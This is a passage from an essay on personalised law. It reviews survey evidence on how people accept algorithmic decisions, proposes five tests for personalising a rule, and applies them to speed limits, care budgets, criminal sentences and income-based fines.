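No survey appears to have asked a large sample of people whether they would accept personalised law as such. In 2024, Stremitzer called for research on how fair laypeople think it is. The available evidence on related questions is mixed.

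In a 2018 Pew survey, 42 per cent of Americans found it acceptable to use automated risk scores for people seeking parole, and 56 per cent did not. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), which reviews this and other research, also describes a 2024 US study in which people generally preferred human judges to AI, though members of racial and ethnic minorities viewed AI judges more favourably than the majority population did. In an online experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), most participants preferred to have an algorithm, rather than a person, redistribute money between people. None of these studies separates dislike of algorithms from dislike of different rules for different people.

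People may prefer mandatory rules to defaults, which they can opt out of. Katz and Zamir (2021), in *Do People Like Mandatory Rules?*, report five studies with 3,103 participants, mostly from representative US samples. For dealings between businesses and customers, participants tended to rate mandatory rules as more desirable than defaults or duties to disclose information.

Drivers already personalise their speed to some extent. In focus groups and a nationally representative survey of US drivers, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) found that many judge speed by the traffic, the road, their vehicle and their own skill as well as by the posted limit. They might like the idea of personal limits, but a driver who thinks she is skilled may be less pleased when the program gives her a limit of 79. A good survey would ask people what they think of personal limits before and after showing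 them their own limits.

### Five tests for a personalised rule

Before considering any data, lawmakers should ask whether the rule concerns a status that people should hold equally, such as the right to vote, or a decision that they should make themselves, such as whom to marry. If so, it should stay general. Otherwise they can apply five tests:

| Test | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
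| Agreement about the aim | Do lawmakers still accept the weights after seeing who would get which result? | Keep a general rule, or a standard that a judge applies |
| Measurable outcomes | Will records show within a few years whether the results were right? | Go no further than a readable points table |
| Reversible harm | Can the agency undo a wrong result and its effects? | Use the model only for advice, or only in the direction where mistakes do little harm |
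| Stable results | Does the same person get nearly the same result when analysts retrain the model? | Average many versions, keep one version for a fixed period, or use a simpler rule |
| Workable fallback | Can the agency lawfully switch to a simple rule the same day? | Do not start |

Lawmakers should start with the general rule and personalise it one step at a time. Before testing each step, they should decide how large a gain would justify making the rule harder to check. If the test shows a smaller gain, they should keep the simpler version.

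Broader categories don't necessarily make a rule more stable. Suppose retraining the algorithm can move a driver's computed speed limit by 5 km/h in either direction, and the agency sorts drivers into bands 20 km/h wide. If drivers are evenly spread, half of them are close enough to a boundary to change bands, which would change their limit by 20 km/h.

### Speed limits

Lawmakers disagree about how to weigh safety against travel time, but they choose a balance whenever they set a speed limit. Crashes can be counted, at least across large groups of drivers, and the existing signs are an excellent fallback. Stability is more doubtful, and the agency would have to test it.

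The test of reversible harm matters most. A speed limit that is too low delays a driver by a few minutes, while one that is too high may kill a pedestrian. So if a government wants binding personal limits, none should exceed the posted limit. In the toy example, with a posted limit of 95 km/h, the riskiest third of drivers would get 79 and everyone else would keep 95. This would bring the average cost to 31.15 cents per kilometre and achieve about two fifths of the saving from full personalisation.

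A sensible first step would be a published lower speed limit for novices, with personal advice for everyone else. The government should try this in a few districts, because mixing faster and slower cars could itself cause crashes. It should also consider how long the system would be useful. Levy suggests that automation may erode the differences in behaviour that personalised law depends on, and the driver's skill no longer matters in a self-driving car.

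### Care budgets

A general rule would not work for care budgets. One person needs help with shopping and another needs someone there all night, so the same sum would be too much or too little for at least one of them. The rule therefore has to be personal, and the remaining choice is how complex to make it.

People broadly agree that the budgets should meet needs at a reasonable cost. But the outcomes are hard to measure, because payment records show what the programme spent, not what people went without. The harm is only partly reversible, since the state can repay money but cannot undo a month someone spent unable to wash. The previous year's budget can serve as a fallback if the government gets it approved in advance.

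These answers support using a published points table, with dated changes and an official who can raise a budget. Results would change less often than with a frequently retrained model, though assessors could still score the same person differently. An opaque model could have a smaller role, picking out people whose budgets look too low so that a nurse can visit them. Its mistakes would lead to some unnecessary visits, and anyone it missed could still appeal.

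### Criminal sentences

Criminal sentences are already personal, because a judge can consider the offence and the offender. A computed sentence would fail most of the tests. Lawmakers disagree about what prison is for. Reoffending takes years to measure, and nobody can measure what an offender deserves. No agency can give back a year spent in prison. Stability is also a problem, because points tables with similar accuracy gave different results for many prisoners in Catalonia.

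A legislature should set general limits for each offence and leave the sentence to a judge who hears both sides and gives reasons. A risk score could at most be advice that the defendant can see and challenge. Even this use needs to be tested first, because in one experiment a score made judges more lenient towards affluent defendants and harsher towards poorer ones.

Finland's income-based traffic fines, by contrast, are meant to hurt rich and poor offenders about equally, an aim that is easy to state. The state already records income and can refund a fine, and the formula gives the same result every time. If the income data failed, courts could go back to a fixed amount. A personalised penalty can pass all five tests when it depends on one recorded fact and a calculation that the offender can check.
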